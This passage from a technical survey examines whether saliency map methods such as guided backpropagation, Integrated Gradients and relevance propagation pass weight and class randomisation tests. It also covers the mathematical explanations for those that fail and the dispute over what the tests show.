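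In a third experiment, Sixt and colleagues traced how information about the class disappears on the way back to the image. They replaced the relevance values at a late layer with two different sets of random numbers and sent each set back through the network. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity of the two sets, which is 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other. If the similarity reaches 1, the late layers can change the strength of the map but not its pattern.

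For nearly all modified backpropagation methods, the similarity rose to at least 0.99. For the positive-only rule, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ had the same problem. Giving much more weight to negative contributions, with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = -4$, reduced the problem on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier. Sixt and colleagues also proved why repeated non-negative steps increase the similarity.

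DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method that passed. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as they travel back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, the similarity rose as it had for the methods that failed. The basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation also passed, as expected, since it is equivalent to gradient times input. Most, but not all, relevance propagation rules therefore fail these tests.

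Practitioners had tried to repair the alpha-beta rule by using the basic rule for the final fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule for the rest. On VGG-16, the maps from this combination did change when the weights were randomised, but mainly because whole regions became brighter or darker, while the detail within them stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem.

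Sixt and colleagues also considered why so few people had noticed the failure. Nobody knows what the correct map for a given decision looks like, so users can easily attribute an odd map to the network rather than to the saliency method. ImageNet, MNIST and CIFAR images also usually contain objects of only one class. On such an image, a map that always highlights the main object looks right, and the failure shows only when a user requests a map for a second class.

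The table shows the results for each method. A dash means that none of the four papers describes a separate result for that combination.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels | Different class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes | Pixel values change (Nie and colleagues); same object highlighted (Mahendran and Vedaldi) |
| Grad-CAM | Changes, though SSIM stays high | Changes | – |
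| Gradient times input | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays | Changes |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays | – |
| DeepLIFT | Changes | – | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Little change if only later layers are random | Some change, digit still highlighted | Almost no change |
| DeconvNet | Little change if only later layers are random | – | Almost no change |
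| Alpha-beta rule, usual settings | Little change if only later layers are random | – | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change reported, but the code had an error | – | – |

### Object detectors and methods from 2026

All these experiments used classifiers, which give one answer for a whole image. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied the randomisation tests to object detectors, which find several objects in an image and give each a class and a box. They tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on Faster R-CNN, SSD and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. They made maps both for an object's class and for the position of its box.

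For the weight test, the researchers scored the maps of 15 detections by eye. They asked, for example, whether the map of a fully randomised detector still resembled the output of an edge detector, and whether it still highlighted only the object in question. Higher scores mean greater sensitivity to the weights. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1.

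Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. Their results suggest a simpler explanation for part of this. As they point out, EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to modify, so the method acts like the plain gradient there. Guided backpropagation's high score on that detector is therefore a result for the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the choice of method made a difference of four points.

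The paper is also inconsistent about which combinations pass. According to its discussion, all methods pass the weight test, but according to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 gives maps that pass. One difficulty was that the maps of the randomised Faster R-CNN had a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the label test on only one detector, an SSD for marine debris that they trained with random classes and distorted boxes, and none of the four methods failed. Because the study used so few images and had no fixed threshold for passing, it is weak evidence that the results for classifiers do not apply to detectors.

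Researchers were still using the weight test on new methods in 2026. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, a new form of relevance propagation, and tests it on VGG-16 with random weights in the last three layers. The maps hardly changed, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00. Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity to the final layers in older relevance rules.

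*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports the opposite result for SEAMS, a method that searches for a part of the image that is enough to preserve the network's output. Its maps can look like the output of an edge detector, so the paper compares maps from a trained network with maps from a fully randomised one on 100 ImageNet images. The maps had a correlation of 0.278, and the regions they selected had an intersection over union of 0.042, meaning that they shared about 4% of their combined area. SEAMS maps therefore depend on the trained weights despite their appearance. Because the experiment randomised all layers at once, it does not show whether the maps depend on the last layers, where guided backpropagation and the alpha-beta rule fail.

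The procedure varies in other ways too. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and adds a test that shuffles the image's pixels. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the original cascade but leaves out SSIM, because Binder and colleagues argued in 2023 that traces of the input survive the randomisation and can keep such scores misleadingly high.

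## The dispute over what the randomisation tests show

Critics of the randomisation tests agree with Adebayo and colleagues that a saliency map should depend on the network it explains. They object to how the experiments measure that dependence, and to the conclusions other researchers draw from a pass or a failure.

### Absolute values and black pixels

The earliest objection came from Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients. Their *A Note about* (2018) replied to a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues had first reported that random and trained networks give similar maps.

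The workshop paper applied Integrated Gradients to MNIST digits with a black baseline, which gives every black pixel a value of exactly zero whatever the network's weights are. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Adebayo and colleagues took absolute values and compared the maps by rank correlation, which the shared zeros raise. If eight of ten pixels are black and two maps rank the other two in opposite orders, the rank correlation is 0.98 over all ten pixels but −1 over the two that are not black.

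Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 MNIST images without the black pixels. The correlation fell sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. To find out why it did not reach zero, they multiplied images by pairs of unrelated random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424. The maps of the trained and random networks were therefore about as similar as unrelated vectors multiplied by the same image. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

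Showing positive and negative values in separate colours also revealed changes in the pictures. Parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative, and whole strokes broke up into disconnected pieces. Scaling every picture to the same range of brightness hides the fact that the sum of the Integrated Gradients values approached zero as randomisation replaced the network's trained weights.

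Adebayo and colleagues answered these concerns in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their best reply is that some similarity remains even when the signs are kept, since the high SSIM and HOG similarity they reported for Integrated Gradients came from signed maps. Sundararajan and Taly concede that people look at the pictures and not at the numbers. They also say that their note does not show the method to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown it to be untrustworthy.

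In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) traced the remaining similarity to the multiplication by the input. They computed Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without this multiplication. Without it, the map looked random from the third stage of randomisation onwards, and its SSIM was almost half that of the ordinary version. DeepLIFT without its multiplier was also sensitive to the weights.

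They found no such difference for text. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the maps changed after randomisation with or without the multiplier. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the map's value for a word is the sum of its values for those numbers. Positive and negative terms tend to cancel in the sum, and the list has no visible outline for the multiplier to preserve.

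Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend that users look at a map both with and without the multiplier. Without it, however, the values no longer add up to the change in the score.

### Confounding by the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a sound method can fail the weight test because of the images used. In an MNIST image the digit is the only object, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. An untrained convolutional network may also respond to the strokes, so its correct map would highlight the digit too. The method would then fail the test because the two maps look alike, even though both are correct.

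They describe the problem with a causal graph of four variables: the task $T$, the image $X$, the network $M$ (trained or random) and the map $S$. The test is meant to measure the effect of $M$ on $S$. But the task determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the experimenter uses, so it confounds the comparison. The standard remedy is to compare the maps within each task and then average over tasks:

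$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big) \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random network. Adebayo and colleagues in effect included only natural tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks for which they knew what the correct map should highlight.

One of these tasks uses pairs of small ImageNet photographs:

1. They chose ten classes and divided them into two groups of five. The first group included espresso and banana, and the second included baboon and payphone.
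2. They joined one photograph from each group into a single image, with the positions chosen at random.
3. They labelled the image with the class of the photograph from the first group, so an espresso next to a baboon had the label "espresso".
4. They trained a ResNet-18 that already knew ImageNet on these pairs until it classified about 77% of test images correctly.
5. They computed plain gradient and guided backpropagation maps for this network, for the same network before the extra training and for a random one.

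In the printed examples, the maps of the two comparison networks highlighted both photographs. The maps of the network trained on pairs highlighted only the espresso, with both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. The two methods also did equally well on MNIST digits with an added rectangle or circle. One network had learned to name the digit and another the added shape, and each network's map highlighted the object it had to name.

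One task on which guided backpropagation maps change with the network is enough to refute the claim that they are independent of it. But the experiments do not show that the maps are informative about ordinary classifiers. They cover only two methods, and Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye. They also could not request a map for "baboon", because the network had no such label. Their random network differs from the trained one in every layer, whereas the failure that Sixt and colleagues confirmed after correcting the code concerns the last layers.

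Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between methods. However, confounding by the task does not explain why the plain gradient map changed on the same natural images where guided backpropagation failed the test.

### How noise lowers the similarity score

A possible explanation is that plain gradient maps are noisy. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began with a conflict between two kinds of evaluation. They took the 30 regions of an image with the highest values in a map, replaced them one after another with blurred copies, and recorded how far the network's prediction fell. If the highest values mark the regions the network relies on, the prediction should fall quickly.

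Across 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better on this occlusion test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But guided backpropagation ranks below those three methods on the weight randomisation test.

Binder and colleagues first looked at the SSIM. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same position in two maps, it is the product of two fractions. One compares the patches' means, and the other measures how far their values vary together:

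$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here $c$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $c$ is 0.01, this fraction is 0.50 when the covariance is 0.5 and 0.005 when the covariance is zero. Binder and colleagues proved that, for fixed means and non-negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected score. Random noise has zero covariance with any other map, so a method that outputs noise gets nearly the best possible result.

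The gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, and multiplying them by the input keeps that noise. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad average some of it away. A low SSIM after randomisation can therefore mean that the map depends on the weights, that it is noisy, or both. Adebayo and colleagues had also measured near-zero similarity between gradient maps and pure noise, which implies that a low score may mean very little.

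The occlusion test has weaknesses too. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that partly blurred photographs are unlike those the network was trained on, and that covering the regions in another way would give different results. Guided backpropagation could also do well on this test despite its insensitivity to the class, because most ImageNet photographs have one main object.

### What random top layers leave unchanged

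Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers of a network are randomised. They write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part with its trained weights and $g$ is the upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $g$ cannot respond to it either, whether $g$'s weights are trained or random. A faithful map therefore gives that pixel a value near zero in both cases.

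One experiment kept the lower layers of VGG-16, randomised everything above layer 12 and computed maps by relevance propagation. Both before and after randomisation, the surface of a lake, patches of skin and grass had little relevance, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stood out.

Randomising a layer hardly changes the output of some networks. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer and add it to that layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores, and the relevance map stayed almost the same. They used relevance propagation to separate the two paths and found that the part of the map that came through the skip connection was practically unchanged. The part from the randomised layer changed a great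 deal, but it was small. A method whose map changed completely here would have misrepresented the network.

Networks without skip connections also preserve some of the original pattern, because a random layer tends to pass on the strongest signals it receives. Suppose a neuron has two groups of inputs, and every activation in the large group $X_L$ is at least $K$ times as big as any in the small group $X_S$. The neuron multiplies each activation by a random weight from a normal distribution with mean zero. The probability that the small group's total matches or exceeds a positive total from the large group is at most

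$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left( K \sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}} \right).$$

This is about 6% with groups of equal size and $K = 5$, and about 12% if the small group has four times as many members. Regions with strong activations in the last trained layer are therefore likely to dominate the output after randomisation, and so to stand out in the map. The proof covers a single neuron, and Binder and colleagues use examples to support extending it to whole networks.

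The method of drawing the random weights might also affect the results. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, the error when a map is used to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. Infidelity rose by several orders of magnitude on ten images as they randomised the Inception network. They suspect that the rise depends on how the weights are drawn, but they report only one scheme, Xavier initialisation. Adebayo and colleagues had drawn weights from two different distributions and obtained the same results for the similarity scores.

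Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity score can show only whether randomisation affects the map, and that researchers should not use it to rank methods that pass. Their 2022 abstract calls the test "often overestimated", while the version they presented at the CVPR conference in 2023 says more mildly that researchers can overinterpret it.

### Revised versions of the test

Binder and colleagues suggest two ways to repair the test. Experimenters could measure change only at the pixels the lower layers respond to, or they could subtract the part of the map that comes through skip connections. Both are hard to define in general, and the second has to suit the architecture, whereas the original test applies to any network.

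Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two versions of the weight test without that restriction in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), and presented them again in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). They call the weight test the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces the influence of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT replaces similarity scores with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes when the network's weights are random. A map that concentrates on a few regions is less complex than one with values scattered over the whole image.

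The noise generator that passes the original test should fail Efficient MPRT, which measures the rise in a map's complexity after randomisation, because pure noise is equally complex before and after. But a rise in complexity is still a difference between two maps, and it does not show whether the first map marked the right pixels. Hedström and colleagues claim that their versions of the test are more reliable measures, not that the methods that pass them are faithful.

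### Passing as a design goal

Within a year of the 2018 paper, researchers were designing methods to pass its tests. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, start from gradient times input and compute a map for every class. In a step they call competition for pixels, a pixel keeps its value in the map for the chosen class only if that value is positive and the highest of all classes, or negative and the lowest. Otherwise its value becomes zero.

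Suppose a pixel has a value of 5 for the digit 3, 6 for the digit 7 and a lower value for every other digit. The method sets the pixel to zero in the map for 3, because the pixel supports 7 more strongly. The aim is to remove features, such as sharp edges, that appear in the map for every class.

Competition between classes also makes a method almost certain to pass the randomisation tests. In a random network, each class is equally likely to have the highest value at a pixel, so with 1,000 classes the chosen class keeps almost no pixels. When Gupta and Arora randomised any layer of VGG-19, the map went almost blank. In a trained network, the chosen class scores much higher than the others and keeps more of its pixels. Gupta and Arora support this with a simplified model and simulations. They judge the maps produced with competition comparable in quality to gradient-times-input maps.

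This change would let the method pass the test whether or not the remaining pixels were the important ones. It can also remove pixels that matter. In the example, the pixel with a value of 5 contributes to the score for 3, but the map omits it because it contributes more to a different score.

Many later papers routinely include the weight test, often in a reduced form. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomises only the last layer and compares methods by rank correlation. Its own method, Greedy-AS, has a correlation of 0.18, against 0.30 for both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and the paper counts this as a pass. Two other methods in the comparison score lower, at 0.11 and 0.17. *SUNY* (2023) reports that both its kinds of map pass, and illustrates the result with one photograph on VGG-16.

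Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, applied the test to HiT, an image classifier that computes each class score as a sum of contributions from separate patches of the image. The correlations between the maps before and after randomisation were below 0.5. They infer from this that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the low correlation does not support that inference. HiT's construction is better evidence, because the map shows the same patch contributions that the network adds up to get the score. Papers such as *What Pixels Are Enough?* and *Hidden Monotonicity* still used the test in 2026.

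The inference fails because the test compares a method's maps only with other maps from the same method. A program could compute a plain gradient map and then turn it upside down. Its maps would change with the weights, the training labels and the chosen class exactly as much as the plain gradient's do. Flipping both maps doesn't change their rank correlation, because the same pairs of pixels are still compared. The program would therefore pass every randomisation test that the plain gradient passes, even though its maps could highlight the grass when the network had relied on the sky.

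*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, also calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient. The ResNet-34 experiment suggests that even "necessary" should be qualified, because a faithful map has to change only as much as the network's behaviour does.

### Which verdicts hold up

The case against Integrated Gradients and gradient times input weakens the most, because their signed values depend on the network's weights. The remaining problem is that a reader can mistake the outline still visible after randomisation for something the network has learned.

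Guided backpropagation maps hardly respond to the last layers or to the chosen class, but the claim that they are independent of the model is wrong, since they changed on Yona and Greenfeld's tasks. Removing an input multiplier cannot help, because guided backpropagation has none, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues still list it among the methods that fail. Binder and colleagues' argument explains why some of the pattern should remain when the top layers are randomised. It does not explain the nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", because the class-switch test leaves all the weights unchanged. The same holds for the usual settings of the alpha-beta rule.

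The plain gradient's passing the randomisation tests is now weaker evidence in its favour, since noise alone could have caused much of the drop in similarity. Noise is less likely to explain Grad-CAM's pass, because its maps are coarse and smooth. Smooth maps also tend to keep a higher SSIM than noisy ones, so Grad-CAM's high SSIM on Inception v3 is not good evidence against it.

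## Mathematical results on what the maps can and cannot reflect

Guided backpropagation and the positive-only form of layer-wise relevance propagation produce nearly the same map whichever class the user asks about. Nie and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this behavior in guided backpropagation, and Sixt and colleagues proved one that explains it in the other method. A later theory is meant to explain both. Other theorems concern Integrated Gradients, which does not share this failure but has a different weakness.

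### Guided backpropagation in a random network

Nie and colleagues analysed a small convolutional network with random weights. It has an input layer, one convolutional layer of $N$ filters with ReLUs, and a fully connected layer that outputs the class scores. Let $y_j$ be the patch of the image at position $j$, written as a vector, and $w_i$ the $i$-th filter. The score of class $k$ is

$$S_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_j v_{ijk}\, \mathrm{relu}\!\left(w_i^\top y_j\right),$$

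where $v_{ijk}$ is the output weight that links filter $i$ at position $j$ to class $k$. All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

On the way back, the signal that reaches filter $i$ at position $j$ is simply $v_{ijk}$. Guided backpropagation passes it on only if it is positive and the filter responded to the patch. It then multiplies the signal by the filter and adds the result to the pixels of the patch. Up to a constant, patch $j$ receives

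$$m_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{relu}(v_{ijk})\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}\!\left(w_i^\top y_j > 0\right).$$

A patch of two pixels with the values (3, 0) and four made-up filters show how this differs from the other two backward rules.

| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C | Filter D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter weights | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) | |
| Filter times patch | 6 | 6 | −3 | −3 | |
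| Output weight | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| Gradient adds | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | 0 | 0 | (0, 2) |
| DeconvNet adds | (2, 1) | 0 | (−1, 2) | 0 | (1, 3) |
| Guided backpropagation adds | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (2, 1) |

The guided backpropagation result, (2, 1), points in roughly the same direction as the patch. The gradient's result is at right angles to it.

With many filters, the resemblance becomes almost exact. Split each filter into a part that points along the patch and a part that points sideways. The normal distribution has no preferred direction, so the sideways parts are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and they average to zero. The parts along the patch cannot cancel, because a filter responds only if its part along the patch is positive. About half the filters respond, and the average length of this part among them is about $0.8c$. Counting the other half as zero gives

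$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[ w\, \mathbf{1}\!\left(w^\top y_j > 0\right) \right] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert} \approx 0.4\,c\, \frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert}.$$

The average of the responding filters is therefore a scaled copy of the patch. The output weights are independent of the filters, and their positive parts contribute another factor of $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is the same for every class, so the chosen class does not affect the result. Putting the patches back in place redraws the image.

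In the last step, Nie and colleagues simplify by assuming that all patches have the same length $\lVert y_j \rVert$ and by ignoring the image's border, where fewer patches overlap. In a real photograph the lengths differ. The formula scales every patch to length 1, so a faint patch contributes as much as a strong one, and the result resembles the image with its contrast evened out.

They also show that depth changes little in a random network. The signals reaching the first convolutional layer from a stack of random layers are approximately independent and normally distributed around zero, like the output weights in the small network.

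### The role of filters and pooling

To keep the error of the average below $\varepsilon$, the network needs on the order of $p/\varepsilon^2$ filters, apart from some smaller factors, where $p$ is the number of weights in each filter. A 3 by 3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimate that at most a few thousand such filters are enough for an error of 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each neuron has a weight for each of the 150,528 input values, and the same calculation gives about 15 million neurons.

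Their experiments are consistent with this. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of the tabby cat in the photograph when the network used 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels, but noise when a fully connected layer of 4,096 random neurons replaced the filters. Even on a smaller, 64 by 64 pixel image, 70,000 fully connected neurons gave a worse picture than 64 filters. The small filters that make the pictures clear are part of a convolutional network's design and are present before training.

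The DeconvNet ignores whether a filter responded, so it averages over all filters, not just those that responded. That average is zero, so the map of the three-layer network is noise. When Nie and colleagues added max pooling, the cat became visible in the map. The largest output in a neighbourhood usually comes from a position where the filter responded, and the pooling switches send the backward signal only to that position. Max pooling therefore restores the condition that the filter responded, $w_i^\top y_j > 0$.

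The restoration is imperfect because pooling picks a position even when a filter responds nowhere in a neighbourhood, and keeps only one position when it responds in several. Adding filters does not remove these errors, though it does remove those of guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues think the pooling errors may cause the texture-like pattern in DeconvNet pictures.

The plain gradient depends on which filters responded, but it multiplies those filters by output weights of both signs, so positive and negative copies of the patch cancel on average and leave random noise. The image slightly affects how much this noise varies in each direction, but the effect is negligible for an image of realistic size. Noise is a reasonable map for this network because its class scores have no meaning.

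### What changes with trained weights

The theorem does not apply to a trained network, because its filters are not random. Nie and colleagues give a two-step argument for trained networks.

First, trained filters respond to only some kinds of patch. Many filters in the first layer detect edges, so a patch of plain sky gets little response and drops out of the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches, leaving a partial copy of the image. This fits Yona and Greenfeld's experiment with paired photographs, in which the guided backpropagation map showed the espresso but not the baboon. Training on those pairs could have changed which patches the filters respond to.

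The second step concerns the class. Nie and colleagues compared two randomly chosen neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found that their weights had nearly the same histograms. They infer that a backward pass from either neuron would give nearly the same picture. If this holds for all the neurons in that layer, the class score only determines how nearly identical pictures are weighted in a sum, so the choice of class hardly matters.

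This inference is weak because a histogram shows how many weights of each size a neuron has, but not which inputs they belong to. Two neurons with identical histograms can therefore respond to quite different patterns. For trained networks, the better evidence comes from the experiments in which the maps for different classes barely differed.

### Products of non-negative matrices

Leon Sixt, whom Nie and colleagues thank for pointing out an error in their proof, later studied the positive-only rule with two colleagues. This is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. At each layer, it multiplies the relevance values by a matrix $Z_l$ whose entries are the shares that each neuron hands down to the neurons below it. The shares are never negative, and each column adds up to 1. The map is the result of all these multiplications:

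$$r_0 = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r_n$$

Here $r_n$ holds the relevance at the output, where the user chooses the class.

Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices tends towards a matrix of rank one as its length grows. In a rank-one matrix, all columns are multiples of a single column $q$, so the matrix has the form $q\gamma^\top$. Multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives

$$q\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, q.$$

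The factor in brackets is a number, so what the later layers contribute through $v$ can only strengthen or weaken the pattern $q$, or reverse its sign. Programs usually rescale a map before displaying it, which removes any change in strength.

The reason is that each column of $Z_1 Z_2$ is a mixture of the columns of $Z_1$ with non-negative weights, so it lies between them. Each further multiplication mixes the columns again. The proof shows that the largest angle between any two columns never grows and, under the theorem's conditions, shrinks to zero.

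A small matrix shows how quickly this can happen:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.61 & 0.52 \\ 0.39 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^5 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.57247 & 0.57004 \\ 0.42753 & 0.42996 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two columns of $A$ differ by 0.3 in each entry, and those of $A^2$ by 0.09. Each further multiplication by $A$ reduces the difference to 30% of its previous value, so the columns of $A^5$ differ by $0.3^5$, or about 0.0024. If the relevance at the top is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", the two maps are the two columns of $A^5$, and no viewer could tell them apart.

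In 2018, Gu and colleagues proposed making relevance maps more sensitive to the class by subtracting the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. In the example, subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map and rescaling the result would make the difference of 0.0024 visible. But this does not change the multiplications, and Sixt and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem remains.

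### The limits of the rank-one theorem

The theorem concerns infinitely long products of matrices. The sequence of matrices must approach a limit in which no column is entirely zero and no two columns are at right angles. The networks in these experiments have at most a few dozen layers, so Sixt and colleagues simulated products of random matrices with the same numbers of channels as VGG-16's layers. When the matrices were non-negative and half their entries were zero, the columns of the product became identical, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications.

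Convolutional layers slow this process. Two neurons at distant positions share no inputs, so their columns are at right angles, which is one of the excluded cases. With 1 by 1 filters, positions never mix, and the columns become alike only within each position. Overlapping 3 by 3 filters gradually mix neighbouring positions. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 have only 7 by 7 positions, so a few such filters in sequence are enough to mix the whole image.

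This explains why using the basic rule for the fully connected layers only partly repaired the alpha-beta rule on VGG-16. Distant positions had not mixed, so the later layers could still change the brightness of whole regions but not the detail within them.

The theorem does not cover the common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$, because its matrices contain negative entries. (Sixt and colleagues write this setting as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ because their formula has a minus sign before $\beta$.) The evidence that this setting also loses class information is experimental. In the simulations, matrices with negative entries still produced nearly parallel columns if those entries were small enough compared with the positive ones.

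Larger negative entries can prevent this. If the 0.4 in matrix $A$ becomes −0.4, the product of five copies has columns (−0.14, 0.12) and (−0.16, −0.18), which are almost perpendicular. The true gradient is a product of matrices with weights of both signs, so the theorem does not apply to it.

DeepLIFT escapes for a related reason. It keeps separate records of positive relevance $r^+$ and negative relevance $r^-$, and in a linear layer it computes the positive record as

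$$r^+_l = M \odot \left( W_+^\top r^+_{l+1} + W_-^\top r^-_{l+1} \right).$$

$W_+$ and $W_-$ contain the layer's positive and negative weights, and $M$ selects the neurons whose activation is higher than for the reference input. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive relevance, so each record affects the other at every layer. Without this exchange, the positive record would pass only through non-negative matrices. The negative record would pass only through matrices with no positive entries, and the product of any two of those is non-negative, so the theorem would apply to both records. This is consistent with what Sixt and colleagues found when they removed the exchange.

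Guided backpropagation needs a separate explanation because it uses the original weights, both positive and negative, and its additional ReLU means the backward pass is no longer a series of matrix multiplications. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues' analysis for this method.

### Maps as the information a network uses

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) doubt that such similar maps need two explanations. They argue that guided backpropagation, the positive-only rule and two related methods all delete gradient terms that point away from the layer's activations. They call this a negative filtering rule.

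In the example with four made-up filters, filter A adds (2, 1) to the gradient and filter B adds (−2, 1). Their dot products with the patch (3, 0) are 6 and −6, which cancel, so the sum of the two terms does not resemble the patch. Guided backpropagation deletes filter B's term, leaving (2, 1), which does resemble the patch.

Zheng and colleagues measure the resemblance between a map $R$ and an image $x$ as the cosine of the angle between them, which they call alignment:

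$$\frac{\langle R, x \rangle}{\lVert R \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert}$$

They prove two theorems about it, each for a network with one hidden layer. The first extends Nie and colleagues' result to all negative filtering rules and to any distribution of random weights with mean zero and no preferred direction. The weights do not have to be normally distributed, because the argument about sideways parts uses only the lack of a preferred direction.

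Their second theorem is meant to show how alignment builds up over several layers. If the backward signal reaching a hidden layer is proportional to that layer's activations, the final map is at least as well aligned with the image as it would be if the signal were made of independent random values. Alignment in the upper layers should therefore improve alignment further down. The theorem assumes that the weight vectors of the layer's neurons all have the same length and are at right angles to each other.

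These conditions nearly held in a VGG-16 with random weights, but in the trained network the weight vectors were more alike and their lengths varied more. The theorem therefore applies least well to trained networks, the ones people want to explain. The alignment was also weaker in the trained network, but it still rose as Zheng and colleagues replaced the true gradient with a negative filtering rule in more and more layers, starting from the top.

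On this account, randomising the top layers changes the map little because random weights also produce alignment. On the same account, these methods do well on occlusion tests because pixels with high values feed many active neurons, so covering them disrupts the network's output.

#### Tests against the earlier explanations

To compare their theory with Nie and colleagues', Zheng and colleagues gave VGG-16 three kinds of random weights. They drew the first kind from a normal distribution and the second from a ring, neither of which has a preferred direction. For the third, they drew each weight uniformly from between −1 and 1, which favours some directions. Alignment was about equally good for the first two and much worse for the third.

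Nie and colleagues proved only that normally distributed weights are sufficient for redrawing the image, not that they are necessary. Their theory therefore doesn't predict better alignment for the normal distribution than for the ring, although Zheng and colleagues say it does. The experiment supports the broader theorem without contradicting the narrower one.

For the comparison with Sixt and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues deleted weights from the top layers instead of randomising them. They kept only 0.25% of the input neurons in the linear layers and only the first row and column of each filter in the convolutional layers. The maps lost much of their content, far more than after randomisation. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, under which no change to the top layers should affect the maps.

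The result rules out the strongest version of that explanation, in which the top layers can only rescale the whole map. But Sixt and colleagues had already said that in convolutional layers the columns become alike mainly within each position. In that case, the top layers can still darken whole regions, and deleting most of their weights could do this. Deletion also creates columns of zeros and columns at right angles, which the theorem's assumptions exclude.

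A third experiment tested Binder and colleagues' idea that randomisation leaves the map similar because the strongest activations still dominate. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass once from the strongest 10% of a layer's activations and once from the weakest 10% of those above zero. The two maps differed clearly for lower layers, but the difference disappeared for higher layers, so strong activations are not needed to produce the usual map.

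#### What "used" means

Nie and colleagues concluded that a partial copy of the image is in principle unrelated to the network's decision. Zheng and colleagues interpret the same copy as the information in the input that the network uses to decide. In their example of a bird, the trained network's map omits leaves and branches but keeps the bird's edges, because the background does not activate neurons in the higher layers. On this interpretation, the map's values are not importance scores, and a negative value is not evidence against the class.

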